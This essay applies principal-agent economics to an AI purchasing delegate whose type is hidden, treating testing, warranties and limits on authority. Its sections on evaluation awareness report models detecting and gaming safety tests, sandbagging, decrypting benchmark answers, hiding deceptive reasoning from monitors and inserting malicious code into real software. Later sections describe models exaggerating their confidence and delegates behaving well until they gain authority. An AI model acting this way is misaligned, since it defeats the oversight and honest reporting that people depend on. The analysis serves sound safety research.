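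Commitment matters because the firm may not want to carry out its rule when a test fails. Suppose it announces that it will drop the delegate after a single bad test order. A bad type that believes this does harm on about 1 order in 1,000, which costs the firm $1,500 a year. If it then fails a test, the firm may reasonably decide that keeping a delegate with such a small fault is cheaper than replacing it. But if the bad type expects to be kept, the threat no longer deters it, and it can do harm more often. The firm could commit itself by having software automatically withdraw the delegate after a failed test, with nobody able to override it.

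A firm that can commit to a policy in advance can induce a bad type to reveal itself. In the evaluation game, a bad type that hides does 3.7 harms on average. Suppose the firm promises that, with a probability of 1 in 2,000, it will still use an assistant that fails every test. A bad type that fails every test then does 5 harms on average, so it prefers failing them all to hiding. The firm identifies every bad type and keeps almost none. In the rare case when it has to honour the promise, however, it knowingly uses an assistant that will do harm 10,000 times. A firm that hadn't bound itself would refuse, and a bad type that expected this would go back to hiding.

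According to Chen and colleagues, some screening survives without commitment, and also when the AI sees clues that partly reveal whether a task is real. This seems to conflict with the example in which a clue made 1,000 tests useless, possibly because the company there had fixed both its rule and its number of tests. When proof of real use appears in 1 order in 100, running 50 tests instead of 1,000 leads the bad type to take some risks in unclear cases, and it fails testing 39% of the time. But if it gets through, it does almost twice as much harm as it would after 1,000 tests. A principal facing such clues may therefore have to choose between finding bad types and restraining them.

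Chen and colleagues find that, without commitment, testing is useful only if the AI has imperfect recall. Language models come close to this by default, since each new run starts with no memory of earlier ones. They can still notice that a situation looks like a test.

### How often models suspect a test

In June 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, made the measurements. Its score for one of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, was 60%, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

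The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on tests the institute ran on models before their release. In one test, according to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

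Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts test transcripts in which the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect what it did, whereas the institute's 96% counts runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

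A model may suspect a test more often than its written reasoning shows. The institute also found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also work out that an order is a test without leaving a trace in the log. Researchers who can read the model's internal activity may still detect this reasoning.

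A delegate that often suspects it is being tested may still be unable to tell tests from real use. If it suspects a test on 96% of test orders and also on 96% of real ones, it can't use its suspicion to behave well only in tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies both how readily models distinguish evaluation from deployment and how well they can do so.

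Models sometimes mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as evidence against a model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. A purchasing firm's delegate that mistakes a real order for an exercise may spend real money carelessly.

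### Acting on the suspicion

cheema calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. A delegate that always suspects a test and always buys well is a good delegate, and the firm can trust its test results. cheema notes that Anthropic asks for this consistency in the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but complains that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how far awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction.

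In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations than in real use, the opposite of what a model hiding its faults would do. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation didn't significantly change their behaviour. Telling them the correct objective moved success rates substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong one moved them in the other.

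Worryingly, the other experiment found that one model cheated much less when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a tempting opportunity to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the main comparison covers one environment.

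The two results may be compatible. The added line included the fact that the benchmark measured behaviour, so Fable 5.2 had some information about the test's objective as well as knowing that it was a test. In both experiments, what the model thought was being tested may have mattered more than knowing that it was being tested.

In individual cases, models have also acted on such guesses in different ways. Claude 3.7 had read documents saying that a high score on a biology test would prevent its release. In reasoning reproduced by Kovařík and colleagues, it planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the real test was probably whether it would cheat, and submitted the correct ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the model recognising a benchmark of hard web searches and decrypting the benchmark's answers.

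Good results can be ambiguous too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or a better ability to recognise tests would explain the improvement, and good behaviour in tests alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

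The purchasing firm could measure how sensitive its delegate is to being tested by replaying 1,000 recorded orders twice, once unchanged and once with an added line saying that the orders test whether the delegate favours a supplier. If the best offer wins more often with the line, the delegate behaves better when told what the firm is looking for, and the firm should discount its results on invented tests. Unchanged replays are a better baseline than invented orders, because a model that already suspects a test in 96% of invented cases would hardly react to another hint.

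### Watching an agent can make it conform

Observation can change behaviour outside tests as well. Holmström's principal never loses by seeing more, because the contract can always ignore a signal. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) considers an expert who wants the principal to think well of their ability. The expert has good reason to use all their information if the principal sees only how a decision turned out. If the principal also sees the decision itself, the expert may ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do. The decisions are then worse, and the principal learns less about the expert's ability. This happens only when some private information is a better sign of ability than other information. Prat identified the exact condition under which the principal gains by committing not to look at the decision.

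Suppose that on difficult orders the lowest quote is the right choice 60% of the time. An able human buyer's judgement is right 90% of the time, and a weak buyer's 60%. The firm can tell them apart after a few dozen orders if both follow their judgement. But if both take the lowest quote because it is easy to defend, both are right 60% of the time, and the firm will never find out which one is able.

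An AI delegate has no career to protect, but its developer may choose or retrain models according to what reviewers like to see in logs, which can lead to the same conformity. Kovařík and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which a model penalised for showing deceptive reasoning learned to hide the reasoning and kept the behaviour. Being watched can also affect a model directly. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning.

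Prat's argument is about what the agent expects the principal to look at, so a firm can keep a complete log and still limit the damage. It doesn't have to tell the delegate which entries reviewers read, and it can keep some of its checks secret from the developer. It can also judge purchases partly by what it paid and when the parts arrived, because a delegate can produce a defensible-looking comparison of quotes even when the delivery is late.

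## Prices, warranties and limits on authority when the type stays hidden

A firm that has tested its delegate and found nothing wrong still has to decide what to pay for it and how much to let it do. Economists have standard remedies for hidden types, but most of them assume that somebody knows the type. With an AI delegate, the seller may know it, nobody may know it, or only the model may know it, in a limited sense. Terms that work in one of these cases can fail in another.

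A developer selling a delegate probably knows about its common faults. If the delegate gets 2% of orders wrong, a developer who runs 1,000 realistic test orders will see about 20 failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 2 in a billion. Finding a rule that favours one supplier on 1 order in 5,000 takes about 15,000 tests, and a developer who hasn't run them may know no more than the firm.

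### When the seller knows

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens when sellers know more than buyers about quality. After owning a car for a while, a seller has a good idea whether it is a lemon (a bad car). A buyer can't tell, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then have little reason to sell, and most of the cars on offer are lemons.

Suppose developers sell two kinds of purchasing delegate. For every 1,000 orders, a sound delegate is worth $100 to a firm and costs $80 to supply, while a flawed one is worth $40 and costs $30. Half are flawed, and buyers can't tell which, so they offer at most the average value, $70. Sellers of sound delegates would lose $10 at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only flawed delegates remain, and the price falls to $40. Firms that would have paid $90 for a sound delegate can no longer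 get one. Sellers of sound delegates would stay only if at least two-thirds of the delegates were sound, which would raise the average value to at least $80.

With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 1/2, which is worth 3/4 to a buyer. At every other price, the average car on offer is also worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

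Akerlof mentions several institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, including guarantees and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less from the company in future. That should deter a developer who sells many models over many years from releasing faulty ones, but only if customers would notice the faults.

### Warranties

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) distinguishes facts that anyone can check after a sale from quality that is too costly to describe or verify. A jeweller can guarantee a diamond's weight. A carmaker can't easily guarantee that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. If badly built cars break down more often, this promise costs more for a company that builds them badly.

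For a purchasing delegate, the equivalent of a breakdown is a bad order. Suppose the sound delegate gets 1 in every 1,000 orders wrong and the flawed one gets 20 wrong. Suppose also that firms pay $100 per 1,000 orders for a delegate with a warranty, and that under the warranty the seller refunds a fixed amount for each bad order.

| Payment per bad order | Sound seller's profit | Flawed seller's profit |
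|---|---|---|
| $2 | $18 | $30 |
| $5 | $15 | −$30 |
| $25 | −$5 | −$430 |

A flawed seller can make $10 by selling openly as flawed at $40, so it stops offering the warranty once the warranty payment reaches $3. If it couldn't sell openly, it would stop only at $3.50. A sound seller can afford a payment of up to $20. Any payment between $3 and $20 therefore lets sound sellers offer the warranty and stops flawed ones from passing as sound. A test order can't separate the two this way, because a flawed delegate that recognises the test loses nothing by passing it.

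In these figures, 19 extra bad orders reduce the delegate's value by $60, or about $3.16 each, so they are small overpayments, unlike the $150 mistake in order 4,417. If the warranty refunds that amount for each bad order, the firm no longer cares which delegate it gets and will pay about $103 for either. After refunds, the sound seller keeps $100 and the flawed seller $40, which is what their delegates are worth. Grossman shows that a single seller facing risk-averse buyers will offer a full warranty of this kind, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality.

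He makes a similar argument about disclosure. Suppose a seller offers a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples, and the seller can't lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Likewise, a firm should read "an error rate below 2%" as an error rate just below 2%. However, this argument relies on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples, and a developer who says nothing about whether its delegate favours certain suppliers may never have checked.

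The warranty also fails to separate sound delegates from flawed ones when sellers don't know which kind they have. If each seller thinks its delegate is as likely to be flawed as sound, it expects 10.5 bad orders per 1,000 and an average supply cost of $55. With a payment of $5 per bad order, it expects to lose $7.50, so every seller refuses the warranty, including those whose delegates are sound. With a payment of $1, every seller expects to make $34.50 and accepts. The firm learns nothing from the answer in either case, though the warranty would still move the loss to the developer.

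Rare faults make it harder for a warranty to separate sound sellers from flawed ones, even when sellers know about the faults. Suppose the flawed delegate makes 1.2 bad orders per 1,000 instead of 20, but the extra ones are costly enough to keep its value at $40. At a price of $100, a flawed seller declines to offer the warranty only if the payment per bad order is at least $50, and a sound seller can afford at most $20. Raising both, for example to a price of $280 and a payment of $200, would separate them again. But the sound seller would then owe $200 for every trivial mistake, and a firm that collected that much would have little reason to prevent one.

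Tan (1988), in *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties*, considers products whose failure depends on both their quality and the buyer's care. A purchasing delegate is such a product, because the firm writes its instructions and connects its tools. The firm and the developer therefore need the log to establish whether an order was bad and who was responsible. On order 4,417, for example, only the log shows that the delegate wrongly ruled out a cheaper quote with delivery in 10 days. If the firm's instructions had demanded delivery within a week, the log would show that the delegate was right to rule out the quote, and the developer would owe nothing. Since each side could gain by altering the log, both should sign its entries.

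A warranty ties payment to outcomes, though the log had made this unnecessary for dealing with hidden action. The log doesn't show the delegate's type, but sound and flawed delegates produce bad orders at different rates, so the number of bad orders is informative about the type in Holmström's sense. The warranty payment affects which sellers offer a delegate and who bears the loss, though it doesn't make the delegate try harder.

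The payment should depend on whether the order was a bad choice given the information the delegate had at the time, not on whether the parts arrived late, which is evidence about the supplier. If nobody can judge the delegate's choices from the log, the payment can instead depend on average results over many orders, though this is a rougher measure.

### When nobody knows

Akerlof pointed out that trade continues if buyers and sellers share the same estimates of quality. Suppose sellers in the example know only that costs average $55, and not their own cost, since a seller that saw it had spent $80 would guess its type. Firms will pay up to $70, so every delegate finds a buyer, and the average gain from trade is $15. When sellers know their types and only the flawed half trades, the gain averaged over all delegates is $5. A developer who tests privately and can't prove the results could therefore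 reduce the gains from trade.

Holmström's model of career concerns, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (published in 1999), fits shared ignorance better than Akerlof's. Neither a manager nor the employers know how talented the manager is. Output in each period t is

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t

where η is talent, a_t is effort and ε_t is luck. Everyone sees the output, and employers compete for the manager, so the next wage equals the output they expect. Their new estimate of talent is an average of the old estimate and the latest evidence, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

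A firm and a developer could learn about a delegate in the same way. Suppose both expect it to save an average of $10 per order against list prices, and their uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of $5. Savings on individual orders vary with a standard deviation of $50. The results of 100 orders then count as much as the initial estimate, so if those orders save $4 each on average, both revise their estimate to $7. After 10,000 orders, the initial estimate has only 1% of the weight.

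The two sides can adjust the price as they learn about the delegate. If a sound delegate gets 0.1% of orders wrong, an unsound one gets 2% wrong, and the two types are equally likely at the start, the delegate is worth $70 per 1,000 orders. If the first 100 orders contain no bad one, the probability that the delegate is sound rises to 87% and its value to $92. If they contain exactly one, the probability falls to 25% and the value to $55. A short first contract with a price review would let both sides use this information, but it won't help much with a rule that produces two bad orders a year.

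Holmström was mainly interested in effort. His manager works hard to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so a manager who slacked would look less talented than they are. As employers become surer of the manager's talent, new results affect the wage less, and effort falls towards zero unless talent itself keeps changing. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the mathematics and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

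An AI delegate has no career, so this part of the model applies to the developer. In the two-period version that Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, restate, an extra dollar of output today raises the agent's later wage, in today's money, by

δ · σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

where δ is the value today of a dollar next period, σ_θ² is the variance of talent and σ_ε² is the variance of luck. If δ is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the agent gains 45 cents. If luck varies nine times as much as talent, the gain is 9 cents. A developer gains little reputation from extra care when its customers' results are mostly noise, or when they have already made up their minds. Each new model partly reopens the question, which should keep some incentive alive.

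When agents have career concerns, meaning they work to build a reputation, more information about their performance can weaken incentives as well as strengthen them. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of an exam, where reporting only pass or fail instead of the grade can strengthen incentives for students near the threshold. Similarly, a developer that could narrowly miss a certificate might work harder to earn it than it would if its exact error rate were published.

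### When only the model could know

A model may have information about a particular task that neither the developer nor the firm has, such as how likely it is to get the task right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that reports this probability as high or low before a user decides whether to hand over the task. The agent earns a fee for every task it receives, even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or able, and sees its results only on the tasks handed over.

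Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of the two-period game. If users believed that agents always reported honestly, they would blame bad luck for every failure after a high report. An agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation.

They also put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report came from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what an honest agent would have added. Most of that loss, 71%, would remain even for a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, because the information was no longer in the reports.

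In a test with real mathematics questions, the model estimated its own chances of answering correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.10 when asked directly and by 0.19 in the game. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time when asked directly and 74% of the time in the game. The prompt gave the model a financial motive, so the experiment doesn't show that a purchasing delegate without one would exaggerate, but training on users' approval could have a similar effect.

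Even an honest report covers only what the model can detect about itself. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the probability. Nothing suggests that a delegate trained to prefer one supplier could describe that preference when asked. Reports of confidence might therefore help the firm decide which orders need a human buyer, but they reveal little about the delegate's type.

Unlike the user in the game, the firm can also run the delegate on some of the orders it gives to a human buyer, without acting on the delegate's choices, and compare them with the buyer's. This would show how the delegate performs after low reports as well as high ones.

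### Limiting what the delegate sees and decides

If the firm can't learn the type, it can limit how much the type matters. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned and can choose only what information to give it. The designer decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs treatment is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0.

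In the main example, the designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment. Without the AI, the best choice is to treat nobody, which is worth 0. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to need. At best, the 40% group are exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, which is worth 0.4. At worst, the 40% group are still the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the 60% group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows. The designer then treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

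The AI has less room to lie this way when the attribute isolates a smaller group. If that group is just under 20% of patients, the AI can't make the other 80% look worth treating, because more than 40% of all patients would then have to need treatment.

| What the attribute isolates | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so the AI has no influence | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
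| 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |

These are the corner points of what Fudenberg and Liang call the efficient frontier, which runs from distrust to trust. For each unit of possible gain, the designer accepts one unit of possible loss when moving from no influence to 20%, and two when moving from 20% to 40%. If we treat the weight on the worst case as the probability that the AI is misaligned, the designer should give it the 40% attribute when that probability is below a third, the 20% attribute when it is between a third and a half, and nothing when it is above a half.

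The frontier is a single straight line when fewer patients need treatment. If 25% need it, no false report can make a majority group look worth treating. An attribute that isolates 1% of patients then exposes at most 1% of all patients to wrong treatment, whatever the AI's aims, but it also limits the possible benefit to 1%.

A purchasing firm can limit its delegate in the same way. In the earlier example, where the cheapest supplier delivers one order in ten late, a delegate with perfect judgement saves an average of $185 per order compared with always taking the lowest quote. A delegate with the worst possible judgement pays the extra $150 only when the cheap supplier would have been on time, and loses an average of $135 per order. If the delegate decides 10,000 such orders, the firm could gain $1.85 million or lose $1.35 million. If it decides 100, the firm could gain $18,500 or lose $13,500.

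The ratio of gain to loss is the same at every scale, so a firm that cared only about the average outcome would let the delegate decide all of these orders or none. An intermediate limit makes sense for a firm that couldn't survive the larger loss, or that wants to learn from the first hundred orders. The bound doesn't depend on the policy, so it also covers triggers and faults that no test has found. Fudenberg and Liang consider only AIs that are wholly aligned or as harmful as possible, so their worst case greatly overstates the cost of a delegate that favours one supplier twice a year.

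Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has permission to do. A designer who doesn't know an agent's capabilities can still restrict its access to tools, computing power and transactions, and can change these permissions as evidence accumulates. Tian's results support granting autonomy in stages, but they don't imply that permissions should only increase. If the delegate has a fixed policy, the stages limit losses while the firm learns about it. A delegate that behaves well until it has enough authority would pass the early stages, so the final limit on its authority still matters.

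### When an imperfect delegate is still worth using

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask how much misalignment someone should accept in exchange for better judgement. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides for her. If he wanted what Alice wants, his decisions would earn her 2.33. But he values every outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he earns her about 1.92. That is less than she would get by opening the box herself, so his extra information doesn't make up for his different values.

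Bob can also be useful because he has better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In another example, Alice can choose whether to open one of three boxes and earns 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, and he averages 1.9. Alice would still benefit from using Bob if he kept 1 for himself each time. Reach can also do harm, because some of an agent's extra options may be worse.

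The main result is that a principal needs something close to complete agreement with an agent to hand over every possible decision. After learning what the agent believes and wants, the principal would have to rank the options as the agent does. To hand over one kind of decision, the principal needs only to expect better results from the agent than from the alternative.

The purchasing delegate easily passes the weaker test. Its preference for one supplier leads to bad orders that cost $150 each, or about $300 a year. Its judgement on late deliveries is wrong one time in ten, but it still saves $153 per order compared with always taking the lowest quote. Two such orders a year would cover the cost of the bad ones. This doesn't show that the delegate should also negotiate a five-year exclusive contract. If the favoured supplier were among the bidders and the rule applied, a single bad choice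 could cost more than decades of bad orders.

### When the firm can see only a summary of the policy

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess consider a regulator who oversees a lender's credit-scoring model but can understand only a simple description of it, a linear regression of the scores on a few variables. The regulator can require particular values for the regression's coefficients, and the lender chooses everything else.

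What the regulator controls therefore depends on which variables the description includes. Suppose a credit line secured on a home is a good sign in normal times but a bad sign in a recession, and the regulator worries about recessions. If the description covers only past defaults, the lender can still treat the credit line as a good sign.

The regulator could instead insist on a model simple enough to understand completely. This removes the conflict of interest but gives up accuracy, and the paper shows that it can be best only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe than the disagreement with the lender. Otherwise the regulator does better to allow a complex model and choose a description that uses variables related to the disagreement. The description that best summarises the model's average behaviour is usually the wrong choice.

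Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested this on US credit records, with over 500 variables and more than 200,000 borrowers in the training data. An unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A requirement based on the general summary cut this gap to 0.9 points, and one based on variables related to the difference between groups cut it to almost zero. Both kept most of the model's accuracy. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

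A general summary of a firm's purchasing delegate would probably show that price, delivery date and past reliability explain nearly all its choices, and leave out any effect of the suppliers' names. A targeted summary would measure how often the choice changes when the firm swaps two names in a recorded order. The firm could write a limit on that figure into its contract with the developer, and neither side would have to describe the rest of the delegate's policy.

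A limit of this kind works for a broad preference but can miss a rare rule. A rule that applies to 1 order in 5,000 changes the measured effect by only 0.02 percentage points. If the delegate also makes ordinary slips on 2% of orders, random variation in a sample of 10,000 is well over 0.1 points and would hide the rule. To exclude the rule with certainty, the firm could narrow the delegate's input to the 3,840 situations it can check one by one, but it would lose judgement worth far more than the $300 a year that the rule costs.
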